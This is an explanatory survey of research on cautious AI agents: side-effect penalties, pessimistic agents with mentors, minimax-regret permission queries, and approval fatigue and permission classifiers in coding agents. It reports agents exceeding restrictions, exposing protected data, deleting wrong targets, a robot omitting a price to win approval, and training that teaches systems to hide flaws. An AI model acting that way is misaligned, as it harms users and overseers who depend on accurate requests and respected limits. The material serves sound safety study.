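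In the study, if the robot has learned that the owner wants the papers, it boxes them with a slack of 4 and cleans around them with a slack of 8. The robot can calculate the slack it needs to avoid harm completely by planning once with all its actions and once without the harmful ones. The best task scores for these plans are 10 and 2, so it needs a slack of 8, the difference between them.

This method doesn't require a common unit for minutes of delay and the cost of cleaning a rug. But the robot will use all its slack even if that prevents very little harm. The method also needs feedback about which actions do damage, and Saisubramanian and colleagues intend it only for side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic.

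The right amount of slack depends on what the user will tolerate. In the main example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. If avoiding the rug made the job take ten times as long, the owner might prefer some dirt. The model therefore includes a tolerance setting for each user.

Researchers used simulated users to compare ways a robot could learn about harm. A strict user disapproved of every action with a side effect, so the robot could not tell severe harm from mild harm. A lenient user disapproved only of severe harm, so the robot learned nothing about mild harm.

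There is less evidence from real users. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite studies in which people were generally willing to make minor changes to their surroundings to reduce a system's side effects. An owner might roll up the rug, for instance. This suggests that people will accept some inconvenience, but we can't tell from this how much dirt they would accept. A user's tolerance is also a poor guide when the side effects harm someone else, such as a neighbour who can hear the robot at night.

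### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's agent applies the worst-case rule only to its most probable world-models. Each model predicts the observations and rewards that would follow from the agent's actions, and the agent revises the models' probabilities as it gathers evidence. At each step it lists the models from most to least probable, stopping once their total probability exceeds a number β, which here stands for the level of pessimism. It then chooses the plan with the highest expected reward under the least favourable model on the list.

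In the study, the papers are rubbish under one model, and the owner wants them under the other. If β is 0.7, the first model is enough to exceed it, so only that model is on the list and the robot throws the papers away. If β is 0.9, both models are on the list, so the robot cleans around the papers.

Pessimism discourages the agent from trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, which could be a person or a program known to be safe. Before each step, the agent samples a world-model and a model of the mentor from its current beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. If this estimate beats the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if even the agent's best plan has a worst-case value of zero.

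Their main safety result is the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Let E be an event that has never happened, such as the breaking of a vase. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

Here w is the agent's prior probability for the true model of the world, and c is its prior probability for a second model, divided by w. The second model makes the same predictions as the true one until E happens, then predicts zero reward forever.

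The proof requires that the agent cannot rule out the gloomy model. Until a vase breaks, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the gloomy model probably stays on the agent's list. Breaking a vase then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or, if every plan is worth zero, hands over to the mentor. The designer never has to describe a vase or tell the agent that breaking one is bad.

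The required pessimism can be extreme. The product c × w is the prior probability of the gloomy model. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999. If the system followed the mentor for a while first, the probability of the true model would rise, but the ratio c wouldn't change, because both models fit the mentor's history equally well.

The theorem also has demanding assumptions. The agent's collection must contain the true model of the world, along with every other model that a computer could run within some limit on time and memory. A program must be able to check for E within a related limit. True rewards must always exceed some small positive amount. The theorem doesn't rule out the mentor causing E, so it rules out a catastrophe only if the mentor would not cause one.

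Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the chance of it deferring falls towards zero. It can even do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, and the agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time. But these results hold in the limit and do not establish how long the agent takes to get there. Cohen and Hutter explain that no general bound on its losses is possible because some worlds contain traps, which an agent cannot escape however well it acts afterwards.

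This agent would need too much computation to run in a realistic world. Even the paper's approximate algorithm considers every possible sequence of actions, observations and rewards up to some horizon. With only ten possibilities at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means considering 10^20 sequences. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is practical only with a very simple collection of models, though they hope it will inspire workable approximations. Cohen's later doctoral thesis (2023) developed a faster statistical method for making predictions and measuring their uncertainty, and argued that pessimism based on such measures is a viable way to make agents safe.

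It is also unclear whether a safe version would be useful. In a forum post, also called *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen writes that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before acting and would be less likely to do better than a person.

### Adjusting caution after each outcome

Another approach is to start with any penalty weight and correct it as the results come in. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have an AI agent score several possible actions for usefulness. A group of overseers, which may be weaker AI models, then score the same actions. The penalty for each action is the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for a safe baseline action, an idea adapted from attainable utility preservation. The agent takes the action with the highest usefulness after subtracting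 the weight times the penalty. Then the weight changes:

new weight = old weight + step size × (loss − target)

The loss is 0 if the action did no harm and 1 if it was a complete failure. The target is the average loss the designer will accept.

With a step size of 0.5 and a target of 0.05, one failure raises the weight by 0.5 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.475. Each harmless step lowers it by 0.025, so 19 harmless steps undo the increase. The weight therefore holds steady when one step in 20 fails, which is the 5% target. If steps fail more often, the weight rises until the agent becomes more careful.

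Overman and Bayati prove that after n steps the average loss is at most

target + ((W − starting weight) / step size + 1) / n

where W is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. If W is 2.5 and the starting weight is zero, the limit is 11% after 100 steps and 5.6% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. But it requires the baseline action to be harmless in every situation and the system to learn about each loss at once. If reports of damage can be up to 20 steps late, the limit after 100 steps rises from 11% to 31%.

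The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games in which players face moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as overseers for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no "do nothing" action, so the baseline was whichever action involved the fewest ethical violations. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps in one game.

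| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The violation rates stayed fairly close to the targets. Overman and Bayati think 100 steps were too few to reach the strictest one. With a target of 15%, the agent committed far fewer violations than with no penalty and earned about the same reward. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged what counted as a violation, so the test shows that the method can meet a target when a model judges the violations, and people may judge them differently. In a separate test, weaker overseers also kept a deliberately misaligned coding agent close to its target failure rates.

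The method learns only from harm already done, and it learns very little from each case. Suppose the robot in the study has a penalty weight of 2.1, throws away the papers and then finds out that the owner wanted them. With the same step size and target as before, its weight rises to 2.575, so it would leave the next pile alone. But it has learned nothing about papers, and after four harmless steps its weight falls to 2.475 and it would throw the next pile away.

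A limit on the rate of harm also does not protect against a single irreversible loss. If an agent destroys the only copy of a manuscript and does no other harm in its first thousand steps, its failure rate is 0.1%, well within a 5% target. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes and suggest combining it with monitoring of individual actions.

It would work best for frequent, minor damage that people notice quickly and can repair, such as scuffed paint. For something irreplaceable, the robot has to be careful before the first failure. Cohen and Hutter's agent is designed to do that, but a designer would have to use an approximation that lacks the full guarantee.

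### Whether a cautious system can do anything

Every action has effects that somebody might conceivably mind. A robot that crosses a room wears the carpet slightly, uses electricity and stirs up dust. If it plans for the worst case over a broad enough range of human values, it will therefore find a possible disaster in every action. The same is true of doing nothing, since a robot that ignores a running tap may let the house flood. If every option looks equally terrible, the robot can't use worst-case planning to choose between them.

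Cohen and Hutter's theorem lets the designer choose β for a particular event, but it doesn't guarantee that a single value will prevent every new event. An agent that avoided every new event would be paralysed, because everything it does is new in some way. No robot has ever carried this box through this hall at this exact minute. If the prior favours simple models, a pessimistic model about one box at one minute would have a tiny probability and would usually drop off the agent's list. The prior thus determines which precedents the agent respects. This avoids total paralysis, but a simple event need not be an important one. The first blue box to go through a door may be about as simple to describe as the first broken vase.

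One way to keep the system from being too cautious is to reduce the number of things whose value it does not know. A robot that has watched the people in a house walk on their carpets every day has good evidence that it may do the same. Russell's principle requires restraint only about features of unknown value, so it would soon stop applying to ordinary wear on a carpet. This helps less where the robot has seen little of what people do.

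*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2023) proposes limiting the constraints to harms that people already widely agree about. A negative right protects someone from interference, and the paper suggests starting with rights such as the right to life and the protection of property. A system similar to the courts would have the final say on whether an action violates a right. The AI would learn to predict these rulings and discard any plan likely to be judged a violation.

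A robot under these constraints could still do its work, because crossing a room violates nobody's rights. Adjudication also provides a way to settle what counts as harm, which Asimov's First Law lacks. But the proposal permits whatever the rights don't forbid, which is the opposite of leaving unknown things alone. Property rights would protect a vase that somebody owns, but a wild species or a stretch of open ocean may have no owner. Bajgar and Horenovsky note that current agreement on human rights offers little protection to animals, and they present their proposal as only part of a solution.

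A rule based on slack avoids paralysis more directly, because it guarantees that the robot's performance on its task stays within a set distance of the best possible. That is reasonable when the worst outcome is a dirty rug. If the robot could destroy something irreplaceable by doing the task, it should sometimes abandon the task, or at least stop and ask.

### Features missing from the model

All these rules compare outcomes that the robot's model can tell apart. Suppose the model in the study cannot represent the possibility that someone wants papers left on the floor. The table loses its column for papers that the owner wants, and the robot throws them away whether it uses expected value, the worst case or regret. Being more pessimistic would not help, because the robot can only be pessimistic about possibilities in its model.

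A penalty might still save the papers, since it doesn't depend on whether anyone wants them. But if the camera records the pile as dirt and the impact measure ignores dirt, the penalty is zero at any weight. Overman and Bayati's guarantee rules this out by assuming that at least one overseer scores any other action differently from the baseline. If a harmful action is 10 points more useful than the baseline and the overseers' scores differ by a total of 4, a weight of 2.5 stops it. If they differ by only 0.1, the weight has to reach 100, and if they don't differ at all, no weight will work.

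A system can protect something it has no feature for if it treats unfamiliarity itself as a reason for caution. The robots in Lavaland could avoid lava this way without having a concept of it. Cohen and Hutter's agent goes further by treating any new event as possibly disastrous, whatever the event means. Their definition of an event can include the agent's own action, so the first release of an unfamiliar chemical could count as a new event even if the agent had no sensor to detect the damage.

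Such a rule doesn't help a robot vacuum cleaner whose sensors can't distinguish animal faeces from mud. Familiar kinds of damage are also a problem. If a factory has discharged waste into a river for decades, a system that checks for novelty will detect little unusual in another day's discharge.

Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent in a complex environment rarely sees exactly the same state twice. A robot that stopped for every difference would never finish cleaning, so it has to judge which differences are important. To do that, it needs some knowledge of what people care about, and it may not know whether they care about the particular thing that has changed.

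A person can sometimes prevent damage that the robot would not recognize. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a method called environment shaping, in which the robot shows someone examples of the routes it intends to take, and that person rearranges the surroundings to prevent likely damage. For example, an owner who sees that a route crosses a rug can roll up the rug, even if the robot has no concept of one. This protects only what the owner notices, and only in places the owner can rearrange.

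## Deciding when to ask permission and what to ask

Answering a robot's questions takes time. Suppose a robot carrying a box to the study could disturb 200 things whose value it doesn't know, and its owner needs ten seconds to answer a question about each. The owner would spend more than half an hour answering, and could carry the box in less time.

Companies that make coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer, already have this problem. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by Anthropic that users of its agent Claude Code approve 93% of permission requests. Only about one request in fourteen, then, stops the agent from doing something. That one refusal may justify the other thirteen requests if it saves a database, but people who approve nearly every request may stop reading them.

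As the off-switch game showed, the answer to a question is most valuable when the stakes are high and the answer is hard to predict. The designer still needs a procedure for finding such questions among hundreds of candidates.

### Choosing the question

Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, sort the features of a robot's environment into three groups. The robot may change free features, such as its own position. It must never change locked features, such as a vase its owner has told it to leave alone. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until someone tells it that it may change them.

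This turns Russell's principle into a strict rule. No reward can outweigh a disturbance, whereas under an impact penalty a valuable enough task can. Zhang and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for maximising a total under constraints, to find the best plan that follows the rule. The variables are how often the robot should expect to take each action in each state, and the constraints set them to zero in every state where a locked or unknown feature has changed.

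The robot then discards questions whose answers could not affect its plan. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a switch and turn it off as quickly as it safely can. The quickest path crosses a clean carpet, and others involve opening a door or moving one of two boxes. The robot first plans as though it could change every unknown feature. This plan crosses the carpet, so the carpet is relevant. The robot then plans again without changing the carpet, which adds a box and a door to the relevant features. It repeats this, ruling out changes to different combinations of relevant features, until no new plan adds another. None of these plans involves a third box or a further door, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

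In the worst case, each extra relevant feature doubles the number of combinations. But many combinations don't need a new plan. If the best plan with the carpet locked doesn't move the second box, it remains the best plan when that box is locked too. In the example, this shortcut eliminates 11 of the 16 combinations.

There may still be more relevant features than anyone wants to answer questions about. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the robot interrupt the person once, to ask about k features, and the person says for each one whether the robot may change it. The robot chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret:

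regret(q) = max over q′ and c of [u(q′, c) − u(q, c)]

Here q is the set of features in the question, q′ is any other set of the same size, and c is the set of unknown features that the person would allow the robot to change. The function u gives the value of the best permitted plan after the person has answered. A question has high regret if, in some circumstances, a different question would have led to a much better plan.

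For a small case with invented numbers, suppose the robot can take its box to the study by four routes:

- The kitchen route changes no unknown features and is worth 2.
- The rug route gets the hall rug dirty and is worth 6.
- The garden route is worth 7, but the robot has its arms full and would leave the garden door open.
- The shortest route dirties the rug and also scatters some papers. It is worth 10.

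The robot doesn't know whether its owner minds it changing the rug, the door or the papers, and it can ask about only one of them. Each is relevant because, under some set of permissions, the best route changes it.

| Question | Value if the owner says yes | Value if the owner says no | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rug | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Garden door | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers | 2 | 2 | 5 |

If the robot asks about the rug, the worst case is that the owner objects to a dirty rug but would have allowed an open door. The robot then takes the kitchen route, worth 2, when asking about the door would have led to a route worth 7, so its regret is 5. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the owner objects to an open door but would have allowed a dirty rug, and the regret is 6 − 2 = 4. Asking only about the papers is useless because no route disturbs only the papers. The robot therefore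 asks about the door, even though the best route doesn't go through it.

If the robot can ask about two features, asking about the rug and the door limits its regret to 4. That regret occurs when the owner would have allowed the rug and the papers, because the robot gets 6 from the rug route instead of 10 from the best route. An existing method, the chain of adversaries heuristic, would ask about the rug and the papers, since permission for both would open up the best route. But if the owner would have allowed only the open door, the robot gets 2 instead of 7, a regret of 5.

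Minimising the largest regret ignores how likely each answer is. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that the owner would allow an open door, because they have a cat, but a 90% chance that they would allow a dirty rug. Asking about the door then gains 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 on average, and asking about the rug gains 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. A robot with good estimates of these chances should ask about the rug. The regret rule is more useful when the robot has no such estimates.

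Zhang and colleagues tested their method in 1,500 trials on six-by-six grids with different layouts. The robot had to cross from one corner to a switch in the opposite corner, and it didn't know whether it was allowed to dirty any of ten randomly placed carpets. It received no penalty for crossing a carpet and a random penalty between 0 and 1 for crossing bare floor. Two edges of the grid never had carpets, so a safe path always existed. The robot could ask one question before it moved.

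The method always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and it was much faster than that search when the question covered more carpets. The chain heuristic did well with small questions but did worse on larger ones. Choosing carpets at random worked well only when the question could cover most of the carpets that mattered. The tests measured how useful a truthful answer would be and involved no people, so they don't show whether a person could sensibly answer a question about four carpets at once.

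Yes-or-no permissions are also rather crude, since an owner may not mind the robot opening a door if it closes the door afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried letting the owner give permission on this condition. Asking to dirty a carpet was then more useful than asking to leave the door open, because closing the door takes only one extra step. They also suggest asking about only one box if the robot knows that the same answer applies to every box.

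A poorly chosen question wastes the person's time but doesn't make this robot less safe, because the robot changes only what it has permission to change. A designer can therefore use rough approximations to choose the question, provided the robot still checks its final plan strictly. But the robot needs a complete and accurate model of what its actions do. A feature missing from the model is on none of the three lists, so the robot can damage it without breaking any rule.

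Sometimes no route avoids every unknown feature. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, a 2020 paper by the same three researchers, covers this case. The robot in the paper asks about as few features as possible until it either finds a permitted plan or proves that none exists. If it proves that none exists, it could at least tell its owner that the task conflicts with the owner's restrictions.

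### How much asking safety requires

Zhang and colleagues' robot can settle everything in advance because it knows what its actions will do. A system that works for years will face situations nobody foresaw, and it has to decide in each one whether to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study how many questions such a system needs. In each round it sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what they would do. A catastrophe is any irreparable harm. The system tries to maximise its chance of getting through all T rounds without one:

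μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Here μ₁ is the probability that the first round's action avoids catastrophe, μ₂ is the same probability for the second round if the first avoided catastrophe, and so on.

Multiplying the probabilities makes small repeated risks matter. A system that avoids catastrophe with probability 99.9% in each round has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it for 1,000 rounds. Most learning theory adds up the results instead, so later successes can make up for an early disaster. Plaut and colleagues also assume that the system never observes these probabilities, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened. The system learns only from the mentor's actions.

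The system's regret is the mentor's chance of getting through every round minus the system's chance of doing so. Plaut and colleagues want this regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. They also want the share of rounds in which the system asks the mentor for help to approach zero, so that it eventually needs little supervision.

To make this possible, they assume that the mentor's advice carries over to similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the system does in one situation what the mentor did in another, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from the mentor's by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a fixed number.

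Even with this assumption, their first result is negative. If the rate at which a system asks questions falls to zero, its chance of avoiding catastrophe can also fall to zero, even when the mentor is certain to avoid it. So in general, a system that doesn't keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and asking in one section reveals nothing about any other. Suppose a system faces a million random situations spread over 10,000 sections and asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it takes the risky action in about 45% of rounds. With L equal to 1, local generalization limits the average risk of a wrong guess to 1 in 40,000. But the system makes about 450,000 wrong guesses,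 so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

That mentor is very unlike a person, because their choices follow no pattern from one section to the next. To get a positive result, Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that an ordinary learning algorithm could learn if catastrophes were impossible. A class's VC dimension is one measure of how hard it is to learn. It is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible combination of actions. For example, a mentor might let the robot lift anything below some fixed weight. The class of such rules has a VC dimension of 1, since no such rule allows lifting the heavier of two objects while forbidding lifting the lighter. For the mentor in the negative result, the VC dimension grows without limit as the number of sections grows.

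Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the system asks a question approach zero if the class has a finite VC dimension and the situations arrive with some randomness. If an adversary can choose each situation exactly, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might be following. It asks the mentor in randomly chosen rounds and lowers the weights of policies that don't match the answer. It also asks whenever a situation is too unlike those it has already asked about. The random questions limit how many mistakes the system makes, and the questions about unfamiliar situations limit how bad each mistake can be.

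This system needs to know the class of policies that the mentor's policy comes from, but unlike Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it doesn't need a prior that includes the true model of the world. The guarantee is only relative to the mentor, so a system with a reckless mentor may be reckless too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use AI for applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

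### Deciding what is unfamiliar

A robot could avoid most catastrophes by standing still, but a useful one also has to do its task. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to a system that earns rewards in an MDP where some actions permanently rule out later states. In the paper's example, one action leads to "Heaven", which gives a high reward forever, and another leads to "Hell", which gives a low one. Without help, the system can't tell which action is which or safely find out by trying them.

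Here regret compares the system's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some earlier work compared the two only in the states the system reached. By that measure, a system stuck in Hell is doing as well as it can, because every action there is equally bad.

Plaut and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions on the mentor, the average reward lost per step and the share of steps on which the system asks a question both approach zero. Roughly, a system that becomes very unlikely to make an irreversible mistake also ends up in nearly the same states as the mentor, so it earns nearly the same reward.

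At each step, the system chooses the action it would take without help. It then finds the nearest earlier unfamiliar state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. If that state is farther from the present one than a set threshold, the system asks again and does what the mentor does. A household robot about to push a door would go ahead if its mentor had pushed a door in a very similar hall. If the mentor had always taken the kitchen route there instead, the robot would ask before pushing the door, however well it knew the hall.

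This rule depends on what counts as "far". Plaut and colleagues assume that small distances mean small differences in risk. Their example is two spots on an X-ray, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, a distance based only on width would be misleading, and a better description of the spots would place them far apart. The system doesn't need to know this description or the value of L, but it must be able to measure the distances exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

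Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, the robot has to judge which differences are important. Its distance measure should treat a small vase behind a door as a large difference and a new shadow on the wall as a small one.

The number of questions is also a problem. Ignoring constant factors, the limit on questions over T steps is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state.

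| Dimensions | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% |
| 10 | 534,000 | 53% |
| 100 | 934,000 | 93% |

With ten dimensions, the share would fall to a tenth only after 10^22 steps, and describing a kitchen would take far more dimensions than that. These figures are upper limits, and a system that started with a large record of the mentor's behaviour might need many fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm is not ready for practical use. They have shown that a system can in principle become both safe and independent, but not that it could do so without asking more questions than a mentor would be willing to answer.

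### How often language-model agents ask

In 2023, Ren and colleagues tried a more practical approach in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model proposed several next steps for a robot, and the robot asked a person if a statistical test left more than one plausible. Most language-model agents have no such test, and the model itself decides whether to ask.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran three models through 100 sessions each of office tasks with incomplete instructions and a tool for asking a simulated user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, and in those sessions its first question came on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, on average starting 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

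This was often too late. In a separate experiment, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at fixed points and counted a task as successful if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On one set of tasks, agents given the goal after 10% of the work succeeded on 78% of tasks, almost as many as agents with full instructions from the start (80%). The success rate fell to 50% when agents were given the goal after 30% of the work, and to 39% after 70%, about the same as for agents that were never given the goal.

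In Gulati and colleagues' results on software repairs, agents that learned about a missing restriction after 90% of the work succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 56% for those that never learned about it. This contradicts their conclusion that any clarification after the halfway point is worse than none. However, these figures measure only whether agents finished their tasks. To prevent a side effect, such as breaking a vase, an agent has to ask before it does the damage.

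The tasks came from an earlier benchmark, Pu and colleagues' *LHAW* (2026), which also measures how much each question improves an agent's performance. This measure is useful because an agent could easily ask more often by asking pointless questions.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five newer models, each with four harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its context and carries out its commands. Across 48 tasks, they compared full instructions with versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the restrictions on the agent's actions were ambiguous or missing. The experiment took 20,160 runs.

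| Gap in the instructions | Runs with a question | Runs completing the task | Runs obeying the restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% |
| Missing goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% |
| Missing context | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% |
| Ambiguous restrictions | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% |
| Missing restrictions | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% |

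The agents asked most often when they didn't know what to produce, and least often when they didn't know what to leave alone. An agent soon gets stuck without a goal but can carry on without knowing the restrictions. When the restrictions were missing, agents completed slightly more tasks than with full instructions (77.5% against 77.0%), but every run that completed its task broke a restriction.

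A careful assistant should have hesitated before some of the violations, even though it may seem unfair to judge agents by restrictions that nobody told them about. In one combination of model and harness, agents that had not been told about the restrictions exposed secret or internal data in 134 of 141 runs. Huang and colleagues deliberately provided tools that could reach protected information, so the agents had more opportunity to commit violations than they would in many real tasks.

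Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of answers by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the average result the same model and harness achieved when given full instructions. A run counted as a success only if the agent completed the task and obeyed the restrictions. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the restrictions were missing. The second gain was small because the agents asked too few questions. The questions they did ask were good ones, since about 65% of those runs would have succeeded with full instructions.

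The harness can greatly affect how often an agent asks. Averaged over the six kinds of gap, agents using a harness called NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three harnesses. A developer may therefore be able to make an agent ask more often by changing its harness, without retraining its model.

Agents should also ask more questions when the stakes are higher, but there is little sign that they do. Ji and colleagues tested coding agents on 69 kinds of routine maintenance, such as deleting old branches of a software project. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, varying how clearly it described the action and its target, and whether a mistake would affect only a contained test system or a shared one that people relied on. The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the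 agent and model. Vague descriptions of the target, such as "the old one", caused most of the changes to wrong targets. The agents were only slightly less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake could spread to a shared system.

Ji and colleagues had switched off the prompts that ask a user to confirm each command, so the agents' own judgement was the only safeguard. Prompting for every command would again produce too many questions. A harness could instead maintain Zhang and colleagues' three lists and block any command that changes an unknown feature until a person has answered. A missing permission would then stop the agent as reliably as a missing goal does. Huang and colleagues similarly advise developers to let agents ask about an unresolved requirement before taking any action that depends on it. The harness would have to identify which features each command changes, which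 is fairly easy for deleting a file but much harder for sending an email.

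## Judging whether permission can be relied on

Blocking a command until somebody answers protects the database only if that person refuses when they should. The off-switch inequality assumes that they will, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also showed that an uncertain robot can have reason to defer to a person who sometimes chooses badly. A real owner may approve a request without reading it, or because the robot worded it misleadingly. The owner may also approve damage to a neighbour's vase. Eventually, the robot may conclude that it no longer needs to ask.

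### The cost of a careless yes

In the earlier example with a stake of 100, acting was worth 110 if the change was good and −90 if it was bad, and the robot gave up 1 by asking. Suppose the change is bad with probability 0.9, and the overseer, the person who answers, approves bad changes by mistake with probability e. Then

value of asking = 0.1 × 110 − 0.9 × 90 × e − 1 = 10 − 81e

Doing nothing is worth 0, so asking is better only when e is below about 12%. If the overseer approves everything, asking is worth −71, 1 less than acting without permission.

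Wrongful refusals do much less damage here. An overseer who refused every change would lower the value of asking only from 10 to −1.

Careless answers can also make it pointless to ask about changes that are usually fine. If one change in 20 were bad, acting without asking would be worth 100 on average, and asking would be worth 103.5 − 4.5e. If e were above about 78%, the robot would do better to act without asking.

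### Approval fatigue

Coding agents provide some measurements of e. Until Anthropic began changing the default in August 2026, Claude Code asked users before changing files or running most commands. In October 2025, Anthropic warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% by August.

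Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, which suggests that they read some requests properly, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a command does.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers refused. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate model that judges an agent's commands in place of the user. The table applies the formula above to the results.

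| Who answers | Dangerous commands approved | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Testers, early in a session | about 83% | −57 |
| Testers, all sessions | 86% | −60 |
| Testers, after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | −67 |
| Classifier | 11% | 1 |

The stakes in the last column are still invented, but errors this frequent would make asking for permission worthless even if only one change in 20 were bad.

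Anthropic was comparing the prompts with a feature of its own that replaces them. The testers may also have been unusually careless because they weren't working on their own code, but they knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. Figures from real use also favor the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But this was not a controlled comparison, and the two groups may have been doing different work.

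Many users avoid the permission prompts. By June 2026, 43% of active command-line users had written rules that in practice let the agent run almost any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

Since the testers' attention fell as prompts accumulated, a designer can probably get better answers by asking fewer questions. Anthropic cut the number of prompts by 84% in internal use by confining the agent to a sandbox, an area with fixed boundaries where it can work freely. People can also watch the agent and interrupt it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted more often. Interrupting helps only when the damage is slow enough for somebody to notice it.

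Fatigue doesn't affect a classifier, but a classifier can't detect whether a particular household minds a dirty rug. It also did worse in Anthropic's March test, letting through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. At that rate, asking would be worth about −4. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

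### What a yes covers

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". The agent deleted branches on a remote server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared cluster for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it might have belonged to somebody else.

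Both users had asked for something, so an agent looking for permission could find words in their requests that resembled it. Anthropic instructs the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

A household robot could follow the same rule by asking about the features it will change, and by how much, rather than about an action. An owner who agrees to the robot "using the garden door" may assume it will shut the door afterward. If the robot asks whether it may leave the door open for ten minutes, the owner is more likely to remember that the cat could get out. The robot should also record any conditions on the permission. If the owner agrees to the door being open while the cat is at the vet, that permission ends when the cat comes home.

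### Influencing the answer

Quanta Magazine describes an example from Russell's work in which a robot called Robbie considers booking an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie thinks the room could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with an average of 10. If every value in that range is equally likely, booking without asking is worth 10 and asking is worth 18, because Harriet refuses whenever the room's value is negative. But if Robbie describes the view and leaves out the price, and Harriet always says yes, asking is worth only 10, the same as booking without asking.

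A robot that wants the best result for Harriet and can rely on her to choose well has no reason to leave out the price. The omission makes more sense if the robot's training rewarded it for getting permission. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that when human raters can't see everything, training on their ratings can produce systems that hide flaws in their work.

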